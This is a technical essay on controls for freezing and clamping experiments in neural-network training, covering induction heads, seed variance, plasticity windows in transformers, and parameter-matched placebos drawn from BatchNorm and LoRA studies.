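General harm may also be smaller in large models. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, and that model size makes no difference. This suggests that a language model with hundreds of heads might lose a few without much delay in forming induction heads, although comparing models of different sizes is not the same as removing heads from one model.

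### Clamping each part of the circuit

Besides removing heads, Singh and colleagues gave the network part of the finished circuit from the start and watched how it learned the rest. They kept only Head 3 in layer 2 and clamped different steps of the computation at their correct results.

| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
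| One layer-1 head's attention, fixed on the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| All of layer 1's part in the circuit | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | Layer 1's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| Layer 1's part and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| Layer 1's part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

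(Singh and colleagues give these durations in "iterations", but they must mean sequences, since a standard run covered a million sequences in about 31,000 optimiser steps.)

The plateau disappeared only when a single part was left to learn, so Singh and colleagues count three subcircuits. Muşat and colleagues later identified the same three using a different method. They also proved that in their simplified model, copying forms first, then matching, and then the previous-token step.

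The durations in the table measure how long the drop took, not when it happened, so they are not delays in the sense used here. A shorter drop is weak evidence of a specific role, because a network that receives part of the answer has less to learn. The change from a plateau to a smooth decline is more informative, because the product model predicts it when only one part remains to be learned, but not when any two remain.

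Changing the task gave better evidence that the parts are distinct. Adding characters slowed learning of the matching step but not the copying step, while adding labels slowed learning of the copying step but not the matching step. If either change had simply made all learning harder, it should have slowed both steps.

### Why final weights were not enough

An easier way to provide a finished layer 1 would be to copy its weights from a trained network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this with three trained networks that differed in their starting weights. They trained a new layer 2 on top of each finished layer 1, always beginning from the first network's starting weights for layer 2. It learned much faster on the first network's layer 1 than on the other two, although all three layer 1s did their job correctly.

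The difference arises because layer 2 has to read the previous token from the same directions in the residual stream that layer 1 writes it to. Many choices of direction work equally well, and the starting weights largely determine which one a network uses. A frozen layer 1 from the same starting weights already suits the layer 2 above it, but with one from different starting weights, layer 2 has to learn which directions to read. The speed-up therefore depends on where the frozen weights came from as well as on what they compute.

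Singh and colleagues clamped activations instead. For a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", they first gave layer 2 the version "A A 0 B A", in which each label's position holds the character before it, and recorded where layer 2 attended. They then fed in the original sequence and used the recorded attention to decide what to copy. This solves the problem of mismatched layers, but it also separates information about the current and previous tokens, which normally overlaps in the residual stream. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task a little easier, so some of the shortening of the drop may be unrelated to the previous token.

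### Varying the strength of an induction head

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped the attention of one layer-2 head at different induction strengths and let the other heads train. At a strength of 1, the clamped head put all its attention on the correct label. At 0.4, it put 0.7 on the correct label and 0.3 on the wrong one. At 0, it split its attention equally between the two labels, and at −1 it put all of it on the wrong label.

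With a strength of 1, the loss declined smoothly from the start. The decline became slower as the strength fell, and at 0 the usual plateau and drop returned, because the clamped head was useless and the network learned with its other heads. At −1 the decline was smooth again. The sequence had only two labels, so a head that always found the wrong one also identified the right one, and the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the one the head pointed to. Heads at −0.8 supported a version of this method that was less reliable for some pairs of labels.

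So the response depended on how much information the head gave about the answer, and attention to the correct label was only one way of giving it. Testing only strengths from 0 to 1 would not have shown this. The setting of 0 also works as a placebo, since it clamps the same head by the same procedure but gives the network no useful information. The ordinary curve returned at 0, so clamping a head does not by itself remove the plateau.

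This dose-response curve does not show how long the circuit would be delayed if the head learned more slowly. The experiment gave the network extra help in varying amounts, and the other heads could always take over when the help was poor. Singh and colleagues compared the shapes of the loss curves but did not report a transition time for each strength, so nobody can fit an exponent to the results. They also did not vary the strength of a clamp elsewhere in the network for comparison.

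### The missing placebo clamps, and later work

The clamps on layer 1 and on copying have no counterpart to the zero setting. For layer 1, a good placebo would attach a randomly chosen character to each label instead of the one before it. The information would be just as cleanly separated but useless, so any remaining speed-up would be a side effect. A sham clamp would run both passes and restore the network's own activations unchanged. Neither control should take long to run, since a standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

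Singh and colleagues found that a correct clamp does harm when it is applied to too many heads. Fixing one or a few layer-1 heads on the previous token hardly changed the timing, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely. They suspected that some of these heads normally help with copying, and their ablations support this. When they removed the five layer-1 heads that do not attend to the previous token and kept layer 2's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. Freezing those five heads would therefore be a poor placebo for freezing the three previous-token heads, because it would interfere with another part of the same circuit.

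Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, came closer to a full comparison. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, a task where the loss also plateaus and then drops suddenly. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 throughout training made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn much later. This is a dose-response result in both directions, but they did not scale the attention to incorrect positions as a placebo.

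They also fixed some of the weights at their final values and retrained the rest. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the embeddings and attention weights, but it remained when they fixed the feed-forward layer, even though that layer has twice as many weights as the attention matrices. The number of weights left to learn therefore cannot explain the difference. The mismatch that Singh and colleagues found might explain it, because a finished feed-forward layer has to work with new embeddings and attention that may write along different directions.

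Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) made the most direct extension in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a similar network on a task it could also solve partly from memory, because each character kept the same label throughout training. In-context learning appeared first and later gave way to a strategy that relied on the memorised labels. At its peak, in-context learning depended on three layer-1 heads, since removing them from saved checkpoints reduced it to chance. But when they retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads silenced throughout, in-context learning still emerged, only slightly later. Other heads had evidently taken over. They did not report silencing three other layer-1 heads instead, so the small delay could be due entirely to the general harm of losing any three heads.

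A second experiment in the same study had a better control. The experiment prevented every layer-1 head from attending to the previous token. In-context learning never appeared, while the memory-based strategy developed almost as usual. General damage to learning should have held back both, so measuring a second ability in the same run can partly substitute for a placebo.

They also returned to freezing weights, this time in a network that stayed on a plateau for a long time when trained on data that only in-context learning could solve. They froze layer 2 and the output weights at values from different points in another run, whose data rewarded only the memory-based strategy. In-context learning emerged with values from about 10 to 32 million sequences into that run, but not with earlier or later ones. Every version froze the same weights, so the difference must have come from their learned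 values.

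## Freezing one of two equal blocks: an effect that changed with the seed

In a transformer built from identical blocks, freezing any one block fixes the same number of weights, so freezing one can serve as a placebo for freezing another. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, tried this on a network with two blocks, each made of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The network has about 405,000 weights, with just under 200,000 in each block. Billa froze either the input block, which processes the tokens first, or the output block for the first 1,000 of 100,000 training steps, then trained the whole network normally.

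In networks of several sizes, Billa had measured how many independent directions the activations effectively use. That number collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps, and usually fell furthest in the blocks nearest the output. Billa took this to suggest that the output side of a network settles first and the earlier blocks then adjust to it. The hypothesis was that if later learning depends on that order, freezing the output block during the collapse should delay that learning longer than freezing the input block.

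The network learned eight tasks at once. Billa defined the transition time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for at least three checkpoints in a row. These are the results at the hardest level of each task:

| Task | Untouched run (step) | Delay with output block frozen | Delay with input block frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 8 digits | 800 | +500 | +400 |
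| Reversing 8 digits | 700 | +800 | +400 |
| Comparing two numbers | 300 | +600 | +300 |
| Parity of 8 bits | 1,000 | +1,500 | −700 |
| Sorting 8 numbers | 1,800 | +200 | −100 |
| Three-digit addition | 19,500 | +14,000 | −8,000 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | +500 | +2,500 |
| Two-digit multiplication | Not by 100,000 | Reached at 84,000 | Not by 100,000 |

Billa concludes that the addition experiment gives no reliable causal evidence. With one seed, freezing the output block delayed addition from step 19,500 to 33,500, while freezing an equally large input block brought it forward to 11,500. That result looks like strong support for the hypothesis, but with another seed both freezes caused a delay.

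### What a plain pause would cost

If a researcher pauses the whole network and its learning-rate schedule for 1,000 steps and then resumes, every transition must come exactly 1,000 steps late. Freezing half the network should cause a shorter delay, as long as lost learning time is the only harm, because the other half keeps learning. A delay between 0 and 1,000 steps therefore needs no special explanation.

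Copying and reversing fit this benchmark under both freezes. Modular arithmetic also fits it when the output block is frozen. The delay there is 500 steps, a single checkpoint interval (Billa saved the network every 100 steps up to step 10,000, and every 500 from there to step 50,000). Parity is hard to interpret because it has only two possible answers, so guessing reaches the 50% threshold. Comparison has nearly the same problem, since three-digit numbers are rarely equal.

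The two addition results are far outside the benchmark, and so is the 2,500-step delay in modular arithmetic with the input block frozen. This delay also goes against the hypothesis, since freezing the output block delayed the same task by only 500 steps.

### What the learning-rate schedule can explain

Billa's learning rate climbs to its peak over the first 1,000 steps, a phase called warm-up, and then falls along a cosine curve to zero at step 100,000. The freeze covers exactly the warm-up. If the rate climbs in a straight line, those 1,000 steps are equivalent to 500 steps at the peak rate. Around step 19,500 the rate is 92% of its peak, so a network that was not trained during the warm-up while the schedule kept running would need about 550 extra steps to make up the missed training.

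However, the frozen block then takes its first steps at the peak learning rate, without a warm-up. This could disturb training in a way that pausing the schedule along with the block would not. Both blocks go through this, so comparing them removes at least part of the effect.

The falling learning rate also lengthens long delays when they are counted in steps. In terms of accumulated learning rate, the untouched network took the equivalent of about 18,500 steps at the peak rate to learn addition, and the network with the frozen output block took about 30,300. The difference is 11,800, so the falling rate accounts for only about a sixth of the 14,000-step delay.

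It matters much more for multiplication. The untouched run is censored at step 100,000, while the run with the output block frozen made the transition at step 84,000. Taken literally, the same freeze that delayed addition by 14,000 steps made multiplication more than 16,000 steps earlier. But the learning rate at step 84,000 is only 6% of its peak, and according to Billa the untouched network came close to 50% without staying there. When learning has almost stopped, a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a run ever crosses the threshold.

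### Where a negative delay could come from

An earlier account in Billa's paper was that freezing the input block concentrates gradient flow in the output block. This is doubtful because the blocks do not share a fixed supply of gradient. Gradient clipping does link their gradients, but AdamW largely cancels the resulting changes in scale. Another possibility is that an input block frozen during the early collapse keeps more varied features, which might help with hard tasks later. Either mechanism should also have produced a speed-up with the second seed, unless it depends on the starting weights.

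A slow untouched run is a simpler explanation. Both delays are measured from the same run, so if that run happened to be slow, both come out too low. Another of Billa's tables puts the same untouched model and task at 12,000 steps instead of 19,500. With that baseline, freezing the output block would cause a delay of 21,500 steps, and freezing the input block would speed addition up by just 500. The two baselines differ by 7,500 steps, almost as much as the speed-up they are supposed to reveal. (The main results table does list addition at 7,500 steps for this network, but for two-digit numbers.)

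Chance may not fully explain the difference between the tables. The table with the lower figure requires five consecutive checkpoints above the threshold. For the same run and threshold, that requirement cannot make the transition earlier. The tables also differ tenfold on sorting, with 18,000 steps in one and 1,800 in the other. The set-up may have changed between them, or one may contain errors. Whatever the cause, the baseline is too uncertain to support a claim about 8,000 steps.

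Billa also froze the first block, the last block or the last two blocks of a larger model, with six blocks and 7.4 million weights. The three frozen runs learned addition at steps 6,000, 7,100 and 6,600, and the untouched run at 9,300. Modular arithmetic followed the same pattern. Billa interprets this to mean that freezing a single block is too mild an intervention at this depth. Perhaps any early freeze helps this network, but the difference could again be chance. If freezing had no effect, the untouched run would still be the slowest one time in four.

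### Why the same seed may not make a fair pair

Comparing runs with the same seed should remove some of the chance variation. How much it removes depends on how long the runs stay similar once the intervention begins. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on identical data with no other source of randomness. Changing a single weight early in training led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Wider or shallower networks and longer warm-up made training more stable, but did not remove the sensitivity near the start.

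Freezing half a network from step 0 is a far larger disturbance than changing one weight. It may act partly like a new seed, in which case the frozen and untouched runs are hardly a matched pair. However, Kwok and colleagues compared the trained networks, not when they acquired abilities, and two networks can reach different solutions on the same schedule. A researcher could test the effect on timing directly by changing only one weight at step 0 and recording how far the transition moves. Any delay in such a run would be due to chance, and a few dozen runs would show how large a delay has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

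Using the same seed also does not guarantee that two runs differ only in what is frozen. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, points out that parallel calculations on graphics processors can give different results with the same seed. A set-up like Billa's, which generates its training examples during the run, also needs a separate random-number generator for the data, so that the freezing code cannot change the examples.

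### How much transition times vary

The amount of variation depends heavily on the ability. Aoyama and colleagues trained six language-model configurations with three seeds each and found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point every time. In Kataria's grokking experiments, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean, but it reached 18% in a configuration that barely grokked within the training budget.

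Some abilities are much less predictable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at widely scattered points in training. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten seeds did at each of the two largest sizes. Each test used a single prompt, which probably adds some scatter.

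When results vary this much between seeds, a single seed can easily lead to a false conclusion. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three such cases in a transformer with about 12,000 weights. Single runs had suggested that the model had a hard limit on what it could learn, that the number of processor threads determined whether it grokked, and that running on a GPU suppressed grokking. With ten or more seeds, all three effects turned out to be differences between seeds.

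Billa's eight tasks do not replace eight seeds, because they share one network and whatever made that run unusual may have affected all of them. Measuring many tasks also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. The table has 16 combinations of task and freeze, and addition stands out because its delays were the largest.

### How many seeds would be enough

The number of seeds depends on the ratio between the delay a researcher wants to detect, Δ, and the standard deviation of the delay from seed to seed, s. For an experiment that runs each seed with and without the intervention, Krishnamachari gives the approximation

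n ≈ 8 · (s/Δ)²

where n is the number of seeds. With that many, a real average delay of size Δ has an 80% chance of showing up as significant at the 5% level. The formula assumes that seeds are independent, delays roughly follow a bell curve, s is known and no run is censored. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, set out similar guidelines for reinforcement learning and warned that error rates can be misleading when such assumptions fail.

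The standard deviation s has to describe the delay, not the transition time. If transition times have standard deviation σ in both conditions, and runs with the same seed have correlation ρ, then

s = σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

If early freezing makes the two runs effectively independent, ρ is 0 and s is about 1.4σ. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of seeds needed.

For addition, with a baseline of 19,500 steps and ρ = 0, s is about 2,200 steps using Kataria's typical figure of 8% and about 5,000 using the highest figure of 18%. Billa's results suggest that s is even larger. Freezing the input block caused a delay of −8,000 steps with one seed and a positive delay with the other, so the two delays differ by more than 8,000 steps. The standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, which here is at least 5,700 steps.

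| Assumed s | Seeds to detect a delay of 1,000 | Seeds to detect 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 (8% variation) | 39 | 5 |
| 5,000 (18% variation) | 200 | 23 |
| 5,700 (minimum from Billa's two seeds) | 260 | 29 |

Detecting an average delay of 8,000 steps would take fewer than ten seeds in all three cases. The formula gives too few seeds when the number is this small, because s then has to be estimated from the same few runs, but adding two or three seeds roughly corrects for this. So if freezing the output block delayed addition by 14,000 steps on average, a small experiment could show it. Detecting a delay the size of a plain pause would take dozens or hundreds of seeds.

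The last row is only a rough guide because, with two seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the estimate or many times larger. Krishnamachari recommends a pilot of about ten seeds, which under the bell-curve assumption narrows the range to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Such a pilot is practical for a network as small as Billa's because training all five model sizes in the study, up to 85 million weights, took about 50 hours on one graphics card.

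The researcher can test the hypothesis about the output block without the untouched run, because subtracting one block's delay from the other's cancels the baseline and leaves the difference between the two frozen runs. In Billa's first seed, that difference is 22,000 steps (33,500 minus 11,500), whichever baseline is right. Measuring general harm still requires the untouched runs, but a slow one can no longer make an equal-sized placebo look beneficial.

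## Freezing layers at successive moments

Billa froze each block during one fixed period at the start of training, so the results could not show when a block needs to keep learning. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, varied the timing. They trained a small transformer that solves a puzzle in stages and permanently froze one layer at a chosen moment, repeating this for moments 10 epochs apart. Early freezes caused long delays or failure, and later ones did less harm. They conclude that layers have "plasticity windows", periods during which a layer must stay trainable for later stages to arrive on time. But almost any harmful intervention does less harm when it comes later, so the decline alone is weak evidence for such windows.

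### Three stages of one puzzle

The network has four layers and about two million weights, and it learns Alchemy, a puzzle about stones and potions. Each version of the puzzle, called a chemistry, places eight stones at the corners of a cube. A stone has a colour, a size, a roundness and a reward, and 108 different stones are possible. Potions come in three pairs, one for each direction of the cube's edges, and the two potions in a pair undo each other. Chemistries differ in their stones and in what each potion does, so the network must work out both from examples in its input.

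In the main task, the input shows every transition for two pairs of potions (16 examples) and none for the third pair. If the missing pair is yellow and orange, removing their edges splits the cube into two squares, and the network must predict which stone yellow turns a given stone into. The answer is always in the other square. Rewards also help narrow down the answer because they follow the same pattern in every chemistry. The +15 stone has three neighbours with a reward of +1, the three stones two edges away have −1, and the opposite corner has −3.

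If the question is what yellow does to the +15 stone, the network's answers improve in this order:

1. In the eight-stone stage, from about epoch 20 to 100, the network learns to answer with one of the eight stones in the input instead of any of the 108.
2. In the neighbour stage, from about epoch 100 to 240, it comes to favour the three stones with a reward of +1. Two of them are in the wrong square. The third is the answer, and it is the only +1 stone in its square, so the network is right whenever it picks the correct square.
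3. In the square stage, from about epoch 220 to 320, it learns to pick the correct square, which completes the task.

Saha and colleagues measure each stage with its own accuracy, and the three multiply to give the overall accuracy:

P(correct) = P(one of the eight) × P(correct square, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct square)

When they hid the reward of the stone in the question, accuracy at picking the square stayed ahead of accuracy at picking the stone within it. This supports the idea that the reward pattern normally puts the neighbour stage before the square stage.

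### The intervention and its results

For each freezing run, Saha and colleagues trained the network normally until epoch t_f, then froze one of the four layers or the token embedding and trained everything else up to epoch 1,000. They used 20 freezing moments between about epochs 10 and 200, five targets and three seeds, for a total of 300 runs. Each run continued from a checkpoint of the untouched run, so the two had the same history up to the freeze, whereas Billa's pairs differed from the first step.

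A stage counts as complete at the first epoch when its accuracy reaches 95% and stays there for three more epochs. Saha and colleagues measure each delay in epochs against the untouched run with the same seed, and treat delays of up to 10 epochs as negligible. If a run never completes the stage, they assign it a delay of 1,000. They count freezing moments from the epoch when the untouched run completed the eight-stone stage, to align runs across seeds.

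Freezing any of several transformer layers early often greatly delayed or prevented the square stage. It also noticeably delayed the neighbour stage, though by less. Later freezes caused shorter delays in both stages. Freezing the embedding did not noticeably delay the neighbour stage and had a limited effect on the square stage.

Saha and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other forms of the puzzle. In composition, the network is given all single-potion transitions and has to predict the result of two to five potions in a row. In decomposition, it is given only sequences of two to five potions and has to infer what one potion does. Layers again often had longer windows than the embedding, though one exception they name is the final stage of decomposition with three-potion sequences. The three forms together took about 4,700 freezing runs, none of which included a placebo the same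 size as a layer.

### The moment of freezing as a dose

The earlier the freeze, the more training the layer misses, so the moment of freezing works as a dose. General harm also produces a declining curve. Suppose the untouched network completes a stage at epoch T, and freezing any layer slows all further progress to a fraction r of its normal speed. The remaining T − t_f epochs of progress then take (T − t_f)/r epochs, which gives

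delay = (T − t_f) · (1/r − 1)

With T = 320 and r = 0.75, a freeze at epoch 10 delays the square stage by 103 epochs, one at epoch 100 by 73, and one at epoch 200 by 40. For freezes after epoch 290, the delay is below the 10-epoch tolerance, so a window appears to close even though no layer has a special role. With a milder slowdown of r = 0.95, the window is shorter, because the delay starts at 16 epochs and drops below the tolerance for freezes after epoch 130. A plasticity window defined by a fixed tolerance therefore partly measures how much harm the freeze does.

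The steepness of the curve is more informative than its direction. In the two-weight model, freezing *a* partway through training leaves *b* to finish the job with whatever value *a* has reached. That value grows exponentially during the plateau, so waiting a little longer shortens the delay a great deal. The table gives both predictions as multiples of the normal transition time:

| Moment of the freeze (share of normal transition time) | Delay if the circuit needs the frozen weight | Delay if everything slows to three-quarters speed |
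|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 150 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The published results seem to lie between the two columns. A run of 1,000 epochs with T = 320 can reveal a delay of at most 680 epochs, or 2.1 times the normal transition time. If the two-weight model held exactly, every freeze in the first two-thirds of the normal transition time would be censored, which covers the whole range Saha and colleagues tested. Their later freezes did less harm than this, probably because the other three layers can partly compensate for the frozen one. But slowing everything to three-quarters speed would never delay the square stage past 1,000 epochs. A freeze at epoch 10 would do that only if r were below about 0.31.

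The two stages' different responses to freezing are also evidence against a uniform slowdown, which would make a freeze at epoch 50 delay the square stage (ending at epoch 320) only 1.4 times as long as the neighbour stage (ending at epoch 240). Instead, early freezes often stopped the square stage altogether but only delayed the neighbour stage. However, the square stage was also much more fragile in networks without any freezing.

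### Fragile runs

Before the freezing experiments, Saha and colleagues trained 54 untouched networks on the main task, using three seeds for each of 18 combinations of weight decay and minimum learning rate. All of them completed the first two stages, but only about four (7%) completed the square stage within 1,000 epochs. Because most untouched networks fail at the square stage, a frozen network that also fails there may only have lost whatever allowed that particular run to succeed.

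The network was also extremely sensitive to its learning rate. In an initial evaluation, it completed the eight-stone stage, the easiest, only at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and failed at 9×10⁻⁵. If lowering the learning rate by a tenth can prevent the network from completing the easiest stage, freezing a quarter of its weights might well prevent it from completing the hardest, even if those weights have no special role.

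Selection makes this worse. Measuring a delay requires an untouched run that completed the stage, so the comparison uses the rare successes, which finished well within the budget. These runs are probably faster than is typical for their settings. A frozen copy keeps the luck its parent had before the freeze but may lose the luck that would have followed. An early freeze leaves more time to lose it, so selection alone can make early freezes look more harmful than late ones. Three seeds are too few to average this out, and Billa's results show how much the effect of a freeze can vary with the seed.

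### What the embedding controls for

Saha and colleagues do not call the embedding a placebo, but they use it as a comparison, and it is far too small to match a layer. The residual stream is 256 numbers wide and the feed-forward part of each layer has 512 units, so, leaving out small terms such as biases, a layer has

4 × 256² + 2 × 256 × 512 = 524,288 weights

The vocabulary has about 22 tokens (13 feature values, six potions and a few markers), so the embedding has 22 × 256, or roughly 5,600, weights. A layer has about 93 times as many. If the delay were proportional to the number of frozen weights, and freezing a layer caused a 900-epoch delay, freezing the embedding would cause a delay of just under 10 epochs, which Saha and colleagues would count as no delay.

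Training the embeddings may also be largely unnecessary. In *Growing Transformers* (2025), each token enters the network as a fixed 16-digit binary code, and the layers above still learn useful representations. Leaving the embeddings untrained should matter even less in Alchemy, because random lists of 256 numbers are enough to tell 22 tokens apart.

Freezing the embedding does help rule out some side effects, including sensitivity to small early changes. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), Kwok and colleagues found that an early perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ left two copies of a network with a substantial loss barrier between them, meaning that the loss rises at points between their two sets of weights. An early embedding freeze is a much larger change, yet the neighbour stage still arrived on time. The delays from freezing layers are therefore unlikely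 to come from restarting at a checkpoint or simply from disturbing the run. This also weakens the selection explanation, because a disturbed run should have lost its luck whichever part was frozen. The evidence is less clear for the square stage, which the embedding freeze did affect somewhat.

### Failures counted as 1,000

When a frozen run ends at epoch 1,000 without completing the square stage, and its untouched twin completed that stage at epoch 320, the delay is known only to exceed 680 epochs. Recording the delay as 1,000 creates an artificial jump in the measurements. A frozen run that completes the stage at epoch 990 gets a delay of 670, while one that would have completed it at epoch 1,010 gets 1,000.

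With three seeds, one failure dominates the mean. Delays of 20 and 40 epochs plus one failure average 353, the same as three runs that each finished 353 epochs late. Using the known lower bound of 680 for the failure would lower the mean to 247, while the median is 40 either way. As the freeze moves later and the number of failures drops from three to none, the mean falls in steps of several hundred epochs, even if the finishing runs' delays don't change. The averaged curve may therefore mostly show how often runs fail. It also hides the steepness that could help distinguish a specific role from a general slowdown. Plotting every run, with failures marked as lower bounds, would preserve that information.

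### The missing arm

The most useful addition would be a scattered freeze of the same size as a layer. At each moment, the researcher would freeze a random quarter of the weights in every layer, again about 524,000 in total, so that every layer stays partly trainable. If this delays the square stage as long as freezing a whole layer does, general harm is enough to explain the result. If the delay is much shorter, a layer probably needs to stay trainable as a unit. This second conclusion would be less certain, because the trainable weights in a matrix may compensate for frozen weights in the same matrix more easily than other layers can compensate for a frozen layer.

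Testing the timing also requires freezes of equal length. A permanent freeze at epoch 50 starts earlier than one at epoch 150, but it also makes the layer miss more training. Freezing a layer for 30 epochs and then releasing it would keep the missed training roughly the same at every starting point. A real plasticity window should then appear as a peak in the delay at particular epochs. The scattered freeze would still have to run on the same schedule, because early training is more sensitive to disturbances of any kind.

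Decomposition with two-potion sequences would be a better setting than the main task because all 54 untouched networks completed every stage, so the researcher would not have to select the successful ones. Saha and colleagues used 540 freezing runs in that setting. Testing the four layers and the scattered placebo at nine moments instead of 36, with ten seeds instead of three, would take 450 runs.

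## Controls matched by parameter count

The scattered freeze suggested for the Alchemy network would freeze as many weights as there are in a whole layer. It is a fair placebo only if freezing a given number of weights restricts learning about equally wherever those weights are. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) came close to testing this in image networks in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, but they froze nearly all the weights and measured how well the networks performed when only a few thousand could be trained.

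### Two trainable weights per channel

The networks were mostly ResNets, image classifiers built from convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where its pattern occurs. Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) then shifts and rescales every channel to a standard range and applies two learned numbers, a scale γ and a shift β:

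output = γ · (normalised channel) + β

Frankle and colleagues left all the filters and the output layer at their random starting values and trained only γ and β, which make up about 8,300 of the 1.7 million weights in ResNet-110. The network still reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing and 93.3% for normal training.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether any 8,300 weights would have done as well by training two randomly chosen weights in each channel's filter instead of γ and β. This parameter-matched control did much worse. On CIFAR-10, the best BatchNorm-only result was 82%, with 866 layers, compared with 56% for random weights. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the right label was among the network's top five predictions 32% of the time with BatchNorm alone and at most 4% of the time with random weights. (The CIFAR-10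 results are 26 points apart, but Frankle and colleagues also give the gap as 17 to 21 points, so the 82% and 56% may come from different networks.) In VGG networks, an older design without the ResNets' shortcuts between layers, the gap was 13 to 14 points.

They then trained more randomly chosen weights until the accuracies matched. Shallower ResNets needed 8 per channel and deeper ones needed 16, which is four to eight times BatchNorm's count. So matching the parameter counts in the first comparison did not make the two conditions equally restrictive.

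The difference probably comes from how much each parameter controls. A γ multiplies a whole channel and can switch it off. In ResNet-110, training pushed 27% of the γs to within 0.01 of zero, and setting such values to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. Most filters in these CIFAR-10 networks have between 144 and 576 weights (3 × 3 positions times 16 to 64 input channels), so changing two of them barely alters the filter's pattern.

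The position of the trained parameters in the network also matters. The output layer of ResNet-200 has about 2 million weights, and training it alone gave a top-five accuracy of 2.7% on ImageNet. Training only the BatchNorm parameters, of which there are fewer than 200,000, gave 32%.

When Frankle and colleagues froze γ and β and trained everything else, ResNets lost only 0.5 to 2 percentage points of accuracy, and VGG networks lost none. Weights that can do a lot when trained alone can therefore be nearly dispensable when everything else can learn. Freezing experiments normally let the rest of the network learn, so the factor of four to eight can't be applied to them.

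### Equal counts in transformers

Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze parts of transformers that translate Turkish into English. Each transformer has an encoder, which reads the Turkish sentence, and a decoder, which writes the English one. Its attention weights form three sets of equal size: the encoder's self-attention, the decoder's self-attention, and the context attention through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human translation, and higher scores are better.

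| What was trainable | Share of all weights | BLEU | Epochs to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 24.3 | 19 |
| All but the embeddings | 82% | 22.6 | 26 |
| All but attention | 64% | 22.3 | 23 |
| All but the feed-forward layers | 52% | 23.2 | 26 |
| Embeddings, decoder self-attention and context attention | 41% | 19.8 | 24 |
| Embeddings and both kinds of self-attention | 41% | 10.3 | 28 |
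| Embeddings and context attention | 29% | 18.1 | 40 |
| Embeddings and encoder self-attention | 29% | 18.1 | 41 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers, which hold nearly half the weights, did the least harm to the translations. The two networks with 41% of their weights trainable differ by 9.5 points, while the two with 29% have the same score. Training the decoder's self-attention as well as the encoder's lowered the score from 18.1 to 10.3, even though it left fewer weights frozen. Each score appears to come from a single run, so that drop may partly be chance, but the harm clearly doesn't rise consistently with the number of weights frozen.

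The last column is the closest measure here of a delay. Every freeze lengthened training, and in the top half of the table the increase is only weakly related to the number of frozen weights. But the column does not measure transition time, because training stopped when scores on held-out sentences stopped improving, and a network can stop improving early because it has learned less.

More recent comparisons use LoRA, a method of adapting a finished model cheaply. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

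W = W₀ + BA

A takes the layer's input, and B adds to its output. The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, so it determines how many weights train. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares two ways of adapting an 8-billion-weight language model. One trained 0.25 billion weights through the attention matrices at rank 256, and the other trained 0.24 billion through the feed-forward layers at rank 128. The attention version did clearly worse, even with the best learning rate for each. Bogoychev's smaller networks, however, usually did better with trainable attention than with trainable feed-forward layers. The number of attention weights equivalent to one feed-forward weight may therefore depend on the model and task.

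Parameter counts can't always be matched exactly. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) tested whether it matters which LoRA matrix is frozen. At rank 2, freezing A rather than B raised accuracy by 12 to 20 points on a task that requires answers in a fixed format, but it also left more weights trainable, because some layers have far more outputs than inputs. In the 1.5-billion-weight model they used for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 1,290,240 weights were trainable at rank 2 with A frozen and 1,017,856 with B frozen.

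Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth dealt with unequal parameter counts by choosing a comparison in which the inequality worked against their own result. With A frozen at rank 1, the model had only 645,120 trainable weights but scored 53.50% on OpenBookQA. With B frozen at rank 2, it had over 50% more trainable weights but scored 44.65%, little better than its 42.20% before training. They made this comparison after seeing related results, and the advantage of freezing A mostly narrows above rank 8. The same approach would suit freezing experiments when no placebo has exactly as many weights as the target. A slightly larger placebo is safer because any general harm from freezing the extra weights then counts against the hypothesis.

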